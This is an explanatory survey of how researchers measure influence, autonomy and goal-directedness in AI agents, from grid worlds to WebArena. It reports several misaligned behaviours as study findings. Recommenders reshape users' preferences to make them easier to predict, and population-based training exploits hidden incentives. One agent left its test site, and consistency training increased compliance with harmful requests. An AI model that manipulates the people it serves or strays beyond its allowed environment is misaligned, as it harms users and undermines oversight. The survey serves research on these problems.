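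Song and colleagues checked the method in two text games. In one, an agent moved itself and some boxes around a 5 × 5 grid. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods. Both games are small enough to estimate the same quantity by counting, and the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the grid observations in many ways, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits because it treated each wording as a separate state, compared with 0.05 bits for the new method.

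However, the counts came from the same kind of recorded runs, so this agreement doesn't establish that the estimates measure influence. A goal hidden from the estimator can cause both the agent's actions and its later observations. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor is told at random to go to the left or right end. Its first move reveals where it will finish, so the move carries one bit of information about the final position. But if we forced the first move the other way, the agent would turn around and finish in the same place. In the grid game, the observations list only the positions of the agent and the boxes, so part of the measured information could come from the goal.

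The researchers propose using empowerment estimates mainly to assess agents without setting them particular goals. In the grid game, GPT and other models with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward. Asking a model to reason in writing before each move raised its empowerment from 0.01 to 0.19 bits.

They also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. The table shows some of the results for two of the four sites. Discounted reward is lower when a model takes more steps to succeed.

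| Site and model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit: GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit: o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shopping: GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |
| Shopping: GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shopping: o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the sites, and no clear relationship on the shopping site. A rank correlation across four models with no ties cannot fall between 0.8 and 1, so these figures must include more than one point per model, perhaps one for each training run of the estimator. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most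 0.16, but a correlation of 0.39 is still much too weak to predict performance reliably.

The match between empowerment and performance also depends on how we define performance. On the Reddit site, o3 completed the most tasks of the three models in the table but had the lowest empowerment. It needed more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward.

Some of the mismatches come from real influence that didn't help with the task. In 41% of its Reddit runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for other pages, often the real Reddit, and its empowerment was high because it could reach so many of them. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. They had higher empowerment than a larger model, although all of them failed nearly every task. The error messages depended on what the models typed, so they should count toward a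 measure of influence over observations, but not toward a measure of ability.

The estimates for single actions are more promising. In a version of the shopping administration site where the agent had to find a password and log in, GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password had an average score of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one. The true value can't be negative, so the second figure must be an estimation error. Still, the difference suggests the method could help flag moments when an agent gains access to more of a system.

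An experimenter can sometimes test influence more directly by inserting a different action into a language-model agent's conversation and letting the conversation continue. *The Trace Is the State* uses this method and measures influence as the mutual information between the inserted action and the next agent's response. If the next agent always gives the same response to the same input, the calculation works as it does in a grid world without noise. For example, if four actions are inserted equally often and each leads to a different response, the influence is two bits.

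## What changes when the agent keeps learning?

With a learning agent, we can measure either its policy at a given moment or the learning process that produces new policies, and a score for one can mislead us about the other. Suppose a coin flip decides each day which end of the corridor has food. The agent sees the food but walks in the same direction all day regardless. Overnight, a training program sets the agent's direction for the next day toward the end where the food was. The directed information from observations to actions is zero within a day but one bit per day across days, because yesterday's food determines today's direction.

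If an experimenter froze the policy and tested it for a week, they would find no response to the food, but a recording of a month of training would show behavior that follows the food with a one-day lag. A training process might therefore count as an agent even when its frozen policy does not.

### Autonomy during training

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022), Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues repeatedly paused training and measured the frozen policy to find out how much an agent's next internal state depends on its current internal state and how much on the environment.

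*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources give about a third variable into four parts. The paper explains these parts using eyesight. Two of them are unique information, which is what only the left eye sees and what only the right eye sees. What both eyes see is shared information. Depth is synergistic information, because perceiving it takes both eyes at once.

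For Ingel and colleagues, the two sources are the agent's state and the environment's state, and the third variable is the agent's next state. They use two measures of autonomy that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008:

- **A\*** adds the agent's unique information to the shared information. It is meant for agents that drive their environment.
- **A₀** adds the agent's unique information to the synergistic information. It is meant for agents that their environment drives.

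Internalisation of the environment is the shared information minus the synergistic information. If each state is a fair coin flip, four simple cases give these values in bits:

| What determines the agent's next state | A* | A₀ | Internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own current state, which is unrelated to the environment's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The environment's current state only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of the two, because they always agree | 1 | 0 | 1 |
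| Whether the two agree or differ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two measures of autonomy give opposite results in the last two rows. To choose between them, we already need to know whether the agent drives the environment or the environment drives the agent, which is what a measure of influence should show.

The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with food in one corner at a time. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. At every step before the agent reached it, the food had a 4% chance of vanishing in one version and a 10% chance in the other. The researchers trained the agent with policy iteration, which calculates the value of every situation under the current policy, improves the policy, and repeats until it finds the best one. The agent had no memory, so the researchers defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for.

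Shared information and internalisation rose during training. Ingel and colleagues report in their results that the autonomy curves fell in the grid world, but in their discussion they describe a rise through most of training and a drop at the end. They attribute the drop to the best policies leaving the agent less freedom. When the food vanished only 4% of the time, the trained agent always went after it, and its unique information fell to zero. When the food vanished 10% of the time, the best policy was to go after it only if it was close enough.

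The paper links the rise in shared information to the agent's growing control over its environment, but the same rise could come from an agent that is getting better at following the food. Shared information is symmetric, like mutual information, so it doesn't distinguish control from tracking. In this experiment, the agent doesn't choose where food appears. It heads for the corner where the food already is, so most of the agreement between its destination and the food's location comes from tracking. The agent influences the food only by eating it, which makes it disappear.

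In the second experiment, the agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern, 2, 1, 1. The environment hid the pattern on some repetitions, so the agent had to use its memory. In one run with the pattern hidden 90% of the time, the agent went from about two-thirds correct to close to perfect. It could have reached two-thirds by always answering 1. Shared information rose along with its success. Across 30 runs for each of 11 hiding rates, the correlation between shared information and success was stronger when the pattern was hidden more often.

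The researchers then swapped the visible symbol for the wrong one 20% of the time. Agents whose memory carried more unique information coped better, especially if they had trained with the pattern mostly hidden. When the researchers changed the whole pattern to 2, 2, 2, most agents copied it when they could see it but otherwise produced the old one. The information measures did not predict success in that test.

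These results depend on several analytical choices. Using the agent's location as its internal state gave curves that were hard to interpret, and random starting conditions changed the first half of the curves considerably. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate the four parts, although two methods gave similar results here. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, so the approach doesn't extend easily to larger systems.

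Pigozzi and Levin applied a related method to larger networks in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. At 21 points in training, they measured causal emergence, which is how much the network's 64 hidden units as a whole predict about their own future that the parts do not. Early values predicted the final reward better than standard measures of the network did. However, causal emergence measures prediction within the network, and they did not force any unit or action to change, so the values don't show how much the agent affects its environment.

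An agent can also influence what it observes before its internal state reflects that influence. In Ye's small network, actions already affected one channel of observation while the network's state contained almost no information about whether it had just acted. Feedback about its own actions raised the network's recall of recent actions from 12.3% to 56.5%.

### When a learner changes its own training data

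A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing who uses it and what they like until they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data that the learner causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash.

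They built two simple tests to see which training methods exploit this route. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing just over 0.5 raises the second number's expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25 but cuts the first number's from 1 to 0, so the total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

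The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so they expected it to defect. An agent that mostly cooperated failed the test, because it was improving its score by changing its own future situation.

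Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Population-based training often failed. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It failed more often with large populations and frequent replacement.

A group of five learners shows how selection can favour cooperation even when it is based on only one step's reward. All five cooperate until the first switches to defecting. After each step, a copy of the best learner replaces the worst.

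| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
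| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defection spreads for one step, and then the defectors begin to suffer its effects. Cooperation doesn't spread as easily among defectors, because a single cooperator would earn −1 and disappear at once.

Krueger and colleagues tested two explanations for cooperation separately. When an outer training loop scored agents on their total reward over several steps, the agents cooperated because the loop took later rewards into account, but only if the loop covered more than one step. The researchers also tried Q-learning, which estimates each action's value from the rewards that followed it, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

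The Q-learning agent wrongly credited its current move with a reward caused by its previous one. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed cooperation and earned 0, while its defections mostly followed defection and earned −0.5. The agent's policy was a common cause of both moves, much as the light moves both the forecaster and its block. If a coin had decided the previous move, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5. The failures also required the agent to start in a state of cooperation with an invented memory of a bad defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

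To prevent these failures, the researchers rotated the learners through copies of the environment, a method they call context swapping. A learner that cooperates then improves the next learner's situation instead of its own. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and replacement at every step.

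In a simulated news recommender, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected whether that type of user came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made its users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The copies of the environment had developed different users, so the best recommendations probably differed between them.

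In the two simple tests, the influence was the same under every training method. If we force the second guess above 0.5, the next round's first number loses its variance no matter how the program was trained. Branching a single step therefore can't show which learners will exploit the effect. To find out, we could compare whole training runs, with a yoked learner as the control.

Later work suggests that ordinary retraining can have the same effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers recommenders that developers repeatedly deploy and retrain on long-term measures of success. Each round looks short-sighted, but together the rounds should move the recommender towards the policy that a long-term planner would choose. According to the paper, nobody has yet studied how much practical conditions weaken this effect.

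Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse repeated retraining when both kinds of change happen together. The two kinds resemble what physiologists call reafference and exafference, but they occur over the course of training instead of a single movement.

Language models can change their own training data more directly, by writing it. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained this way lost more quality and diversity when the original human text had a more varied vocabulary, and less when it was more varied in meaning. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models on labels derived from their own outputs. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the source of the labels mattered more than their quality.

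### Mistaking actions for evidence

A model that learns by watching an expert can misinterpret its own actions once it starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model is trained on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

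The model then has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which tells the model nothing about where the prize was:

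P(prize in box 1 | do(opens box 1)) = ½

A model that learned from the forecaster's record without seeing the light would make the same mistake about the block.

The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert starts with a 20% belief in each machine. If it plays machine 3 once, its belief that machine 3 is the best becomes:

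| Result | If the model treats its choice as evidence | If it treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Machine 3 doesn't pay out | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best even after a loss. The expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't, so the choice outweighs the loss. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it got stuck on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times and won only five of its 20 plays. When it treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

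Their remedy requires an expert during training. The model chooses its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The actions in the model's history are now its own, so they carry no information about what the expert knows, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence of it.

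Recordings alone, however many there are, are generally not enough for this method because they don't show what the same expert would have done after a different action. But the error disappears if the model can observe everything the expert's choice depended on, and it is small if the observations reveal most of it.

Treating one's own actions as evidence is sometimes useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that do so deliberately. They model themselves as well as their environment, which helps them account for other agents that are predicting them.

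Current language models seem to make similar errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes on long tasks after seeing mistakes in their own earlier turns. Larger models had the same problem, except those that reason before answering. One possible explanation is that mistakes in human text predict more mistakes from the same writer, so a model may treat its own errors as evidence about the writer it is imitating. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models became more confident after seeing earlier answers in the conversation. They also repeated wrong answers that the experimenters had chosen at random, even though a random choice provides no evidence.

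In a grid task described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning stating that it had looked at the grid again and that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched its preference to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 95%. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form showed that the effect came mainly from the inserted sentence's content.

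A record of an action can also disagree with the state of the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents just after they had changed a database in a simulation of everyday apps. They independently varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. Two language models then continued the tasks:

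| State of the database | History reports failure | History reports success |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 45% of tasks completed | 28% |
| The change is present | 38% | 49% |

A true report helped in both cases. Here the misleading evidence is the reported result of an action, rather than the choice of action as in the problem with the boxes. The two reports differed in wording, and only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. Even so, the models evidently relied on their history and didn't check the database often enough to correct it.

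### Learning to experiment by watching

A model trained only on recordings can learn how to influence its environment if the recordings include experiments and the model can later carry out experiments of its own. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, although the argument of Ortega and colleagues might suggest that such learning is impossible.

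In their simplest test, five variables affected each other through a causal network that changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of the expert, and in every recording, variable D had no effect on variable E. The researchers then let the learner act in networks where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

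In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The learner set each of the five once and left the others alone, even for combinations that never appeared in the recordings.

These results are compatible with the problem of the boxes because the experts know different things. The expert with the boxes knows where the prize is, and its choice reveals the location to the learner. The expert with the variables starts out as ignorant as the learner and sets every variable whatever the network looks like. Its first actions therefore carry no information about the network, and the learner can't pick up false evidence from them. The information about the network comes only from the results, which the learner can also observe when it acts.

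Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was to discover by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples covering two of these properties, then had to solve a case that depended on the third. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The networks of variables in the other tests were small and had no feedback loops, so it is still unclear how well the approach works in more realistic settings.

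A later study, *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), gave language models records of their earlier attempts at tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science game. Shuffling the actions and resulting states in these records destroyed the information about which action led to which result, but barely affected performance. The models seem to have used the records as examples to imitate rather than as evidence of what their actions cause.

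*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) used a yoked design to study how GPT-4o works out the rules of an unknown system. The model did worse when it was given the data from experiments than when it designed those experiments itself. But the yoked condition also left out the written analysis behind each experiment, so the advantage may have come from that analysis rather than from control over the data.

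Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, reversed the order by having the agent watch first and then act in each episode. The agent is in a 5 × 5 escape room with a button on each of three sides and a door on the fourth. Only one button opens the door, and the correct button changes from one episode to the next. For the first 20 steps, the agent's actions do nothing while a white box bounces between the buttons and sometimes opens the door. The agent then has 10 steps to move a grey box to the correct button and on to the open door. It doesn't have enough steps to try each button in turn.

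After about 200,000 episodes of training, the agent succeeded in a high proportion of episodes. It had learned that the button which worked for the white box would also work for the grey one. It wasn't copying the white box's movements, since it started from a random position and couldn't move diagonally as the white box could. Unlike the learners of Lampinen and colleagues, however, the agent could act and earn rewards throughout training.

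During the first 20 steps, the agent has no influence on anything it observes, so any correct measure of its influence would be zero. But what it observes during those steps determines which button it pushes later. Its network has a memory, so it would still learn which button to push if we froze the network's weights after training. To freeze its behaviour completely, we would have to freeze the memory too, and then it could find the right button only by luck.

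## Is influence enough to make something an agent?

If agency is only the difference a system makes to its surroundings, a rock that rolls into a stream and changes the water's course seems to qualify as an agent. So does a switch that turns a lamp on and off at random. A large rock would also have more agency than a small one, even though neither rocks nor switches act for reasons.

The thesis excludes the rock, which observes nothing, but it would not exclude the switch if a light sensor let it observe the result of every flip. The pusher is this kind of device, because its coin decides every move regardless of what the block does.

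Defenders of the idea can reply that influence is only one dimension of agency, or that an agent must also respond to its environment. They can also say that an agent must be something that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

### Influence as one dimension among several

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency. Degrees of freedom are the options a system can choose between, and influence is the effect of its choices. Four describe adaptation: how fast a system adapts, how well it adapts, which changes in its environment it can adapt to, and which changes of goal. The other two are coherence (pursuing the same goal across many decisions) and self-preservation.

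These dimensions don't produce a single ranking. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options. The post suggests that influence, adaptation and coherence might set an upper limit on how goal-directed a system can be. In that case, the random switch has enough influence to pursue a goal but doesn't pursue one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and they treat causal impact as part of efficacy. In their view, influence over the environment is necessary for agency but not sufficient, because an agent must also have a goal.

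They mention empowerment as a possible measure of impact, on a scale from 0 to 1 with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. We can try this on the T-shaped maze with the cheese and the shock, where an agent with three actions can have at most 1.585 bits of one-step empowerment. As a fraction of that maximum, the agent's score would be 1 / 1.585, or 0.63, at the start, 1 at the cue and 0 in either arm. Its impact would go from intermediate to comprehensive to none in two moves, so classifying whole systems would require some kind of average.

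Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, pen, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of activity in its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates that activity according to a norm. For a living cell, the norm comes from what it needs to keep going.

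Influence falls under interactional asymmetry, one of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, although they prefer to define that condition by modulation. None of the agents in the corridor meets their standard, because a programmer set each agent's boundary and no agent's survival depends on how it moves.

Another approach doesn't require influence. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as the beliefs of something solving a decision problem with incomplete information. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts on hidden parts of the world. Those actions exist only in the interpretation, since the machine can't affect its real environment.

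### Why responsiveness is not enough

Abel and colleagues suggested requiring both plasticity and empowerment to be above zero. This criterion excludes the random switch but includes the turn-taker, which pushes the block on some steps and copies it on others, so what it observes never affects what it does to the block. A weathercock bolted to a random switch would be a similar device.

Both halves of the device work, but they are unconnected. In an ordinary agent, the expected effects of an action help explain why the agent chose it.

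### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

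Their main example is a grid world with three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

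Changing p or q can change the best choice:

| Chance of moving as chosen, p | Chance the cheese is on the right, q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | Either |

In the last row, the mouse's choice has no influence on where it ends up, so it has no reason to prefer either direction. The mouse has equal influence in the first and third rows, but it has to adapt by changing its choice to keep getting the cheese. One-step empowerment over its position is 0.19 bits in both rows, because its choice gives as much information about where it ends up when the floor usually reverses its moves as when it usually doesn't.

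To represent this, Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph of the example has three variables in a chain: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanised graph adds a second variable for each of these, called its mechanism, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice, the iciness of the floor is the mechanism for its position, and where the cheese tends to be is the mechanism for whether the mouse gets it. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, for example from iciness to policy if making the floor more slippery would change the mouse's policy.

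The mouse must be able to learn about the change and adapt to it, so the experimenter changes the ice in every run. Changing it in a single run, after the mouse has settled on a policy, tests only what happens next in that run.

The test for agents then goes as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. Draw an arrow if it does, and repeat for every pair, including the mechanisms.
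2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the first mechanism's variable off from its effects. If the second mechanism still responds, the first variable may matter to the system for its own sake.
3. Cut the second mechanism's variable off from its effects as well. If the response now stops, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility, something the agent cares about, if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism.

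The arrow from iciness to the mouse's policy fails the second step. The mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes, because getting the cheese has no further effects to cut. It also passes the third step, because a mouse whose choice didn't affect its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its utility.

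The third step makes influence a necessary condition for agency, because a system whose actions had no effects could never pass it, however responsive it was. The definition also adds a requirement beyond influence, which the random switch does not meet.

It also distinguishes having influence from using it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender whose reward depends on the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Earlier work had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender's influence on opinions would then be goal-directed.

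Researchers use causal diagrams to work out what incentives a training setup gives a system. A companion article, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), explains that the test helps them check that these diagrams are accurate.

The proof that the test finds the right agents depends on the strong assumptions that every agent responds to every change with the best available policy and that experimenters can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. The test also merges agents that share a goal. When a robot helps a person get what the person wants, the test attributes all their decisions to one agent.

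### Is a frozen policy an agent?

If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

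The corridor's regulator also fails. If its pulls began to move the block the opposite way, the regulator's rule would keep it pulling in one direction forever, and the block would be off its mark about half the time. A spinal reflex would fail too, although evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world.

Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But the verdict is hard to apply to policies that can see. Compare three policies with frozen weights in the mouse's grid world:

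| Frozen policy | The cheese moves to the other side | The ice starts to reverse most moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Still goes left | Still goes left |
| Goes towards the cheese it sees | Goes the other way | Still aims at the cheese, but reaches it 25% of the time instead of 75% |
| Also remembers the results of its moves | Goes the other way | Starts aiming away from the cheese after a few slips |

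The policy that always goes left is clearly not adapting. The policy for a mouse that sees the cheese is "go towards the cheese", so the mouse appears to adapt when the cheese moves, even though the rule stays the same. A perfectly rational mouse that could see the cheese would also keep this rule, so moving the cheese is not a useful test of adaptation. Changing the ice is a better test, and the policy fails it because the rule still stays the same.

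The policy with memory passes the test in any ordinary sense. We could also describe it as a fixed rule that takes a whole history and returns a move, but that argument would disqualify people too, since a complete account of how a person would respond to every possible history is also fixed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed. By that standard, a language model with frozen weights can also qualify if its instructions describe such a change and it adapts its actions accordingly.

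*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this easier to accept by adapting the definition. Its "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adjust its behaviour when that representation changes. A frozen network could do all three during a single task, but a thermostat could not, because it has no representation to update.

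### Measuring goal-directedness

The test of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

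The calculation begins with a possible goal. For each level of success at that goal, it finds the most random policy that reaches that level, so that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent achieves it. It then picks the one of these policies that best predicts the agent's actual moves. The score is how much better this prediction is than guessing at random:

goal-directedness = max E[ log₂ m(move | situation) − log₂ (1 / number of moves) ]

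Here m is one of the model policies, and E is the average over the situations and moves that occur under the agent's own policy.

In their first example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model policies go towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β expresses how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or −0.72, compared with −1 for a random guess. The score is the difference, 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses.

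A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. If no action makes any difference to the goal, all policies do equally well, so the most random one is the only model left and the score is zero. We can apply the measure to the corridor, taking any preference about the block's position as a possible goal:

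| Agent | Does it influence the block? | Goal-directedness per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher that flips a coin | Yes | 0 bits |
| Pusher that always goes right | Yes | 1 bit |
| Follower | No | 0 bits |
| Forecaster | No | 0 bits |
| Turn-taker | On odd steps | 0 bits |
| Regulator | Yes | 1 bit |

This measure is consistent with the objection that influence isn't enough, since the ordinary pusher has complete influence but scores zero. The regulator gets the maximum score for holding the block in place, even though its directed information from actions to observations was zero.

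The second row shows that the measure can't distinguish a goal from a defect that looks like one. A jammed motor that could only push right would get the maximum score, because a preference for moving the block right predicts its behaviour perfectly. Kenton and colleagues' test can tell the two apart, since a jammed motor would keep pushing right whatever effect that had. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by calculating their score under interventions, but leave this for later work.

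### Goal-directedness beside a cliff

The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. In three steps out of ten, wind pushes the agent one cell further up than its action would. The agent gains 10 points for each step at the goal, loses 10 for each step on the cliff and loses 1 for each step anywhere else.

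One experiment enlarged the goal from one cell to four and measured the best policy for each version. The researchers scored it against the actual reward and also let a neural network search for whatever goal predicted the policy best. These scores are totals over many moves, in natural units:

| Cells in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
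| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is easier, the actual reward generally scores lower, because more policies do well at it and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it. The best goal found by searching still scores high, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal cells, as if it wanted only those. With a one-cell goal, the search result scored lower than the actual reward. The search can miss the goal that best explains the agent's behavior, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

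The other experiment made the agent move randomly some of the time. With 10% random moves, the score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 2.4, while the best goal found scored 26.1 for the same agent. With 70% random moves, the score for the actual reward was 0.003. The drop to 2.4 seems too large for an agent that still takes the best move most of the time. A likely reason is that a model policy reliable enough to reach the goal would almost never step towards the cliff, so a few random steps in that direction ruin its predictions.

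The result also depends on what we choose to measure. With a flexible enough set of goals, every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model by the text it writes would tell us little. The follower scores zero for the block's position, but it would get the maximum score for the goal of repeating the block's last move. A system's score may be misleadingly low if we fail to measure what it pursues. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the world.

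However, researchers don't always have to look far ahead. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

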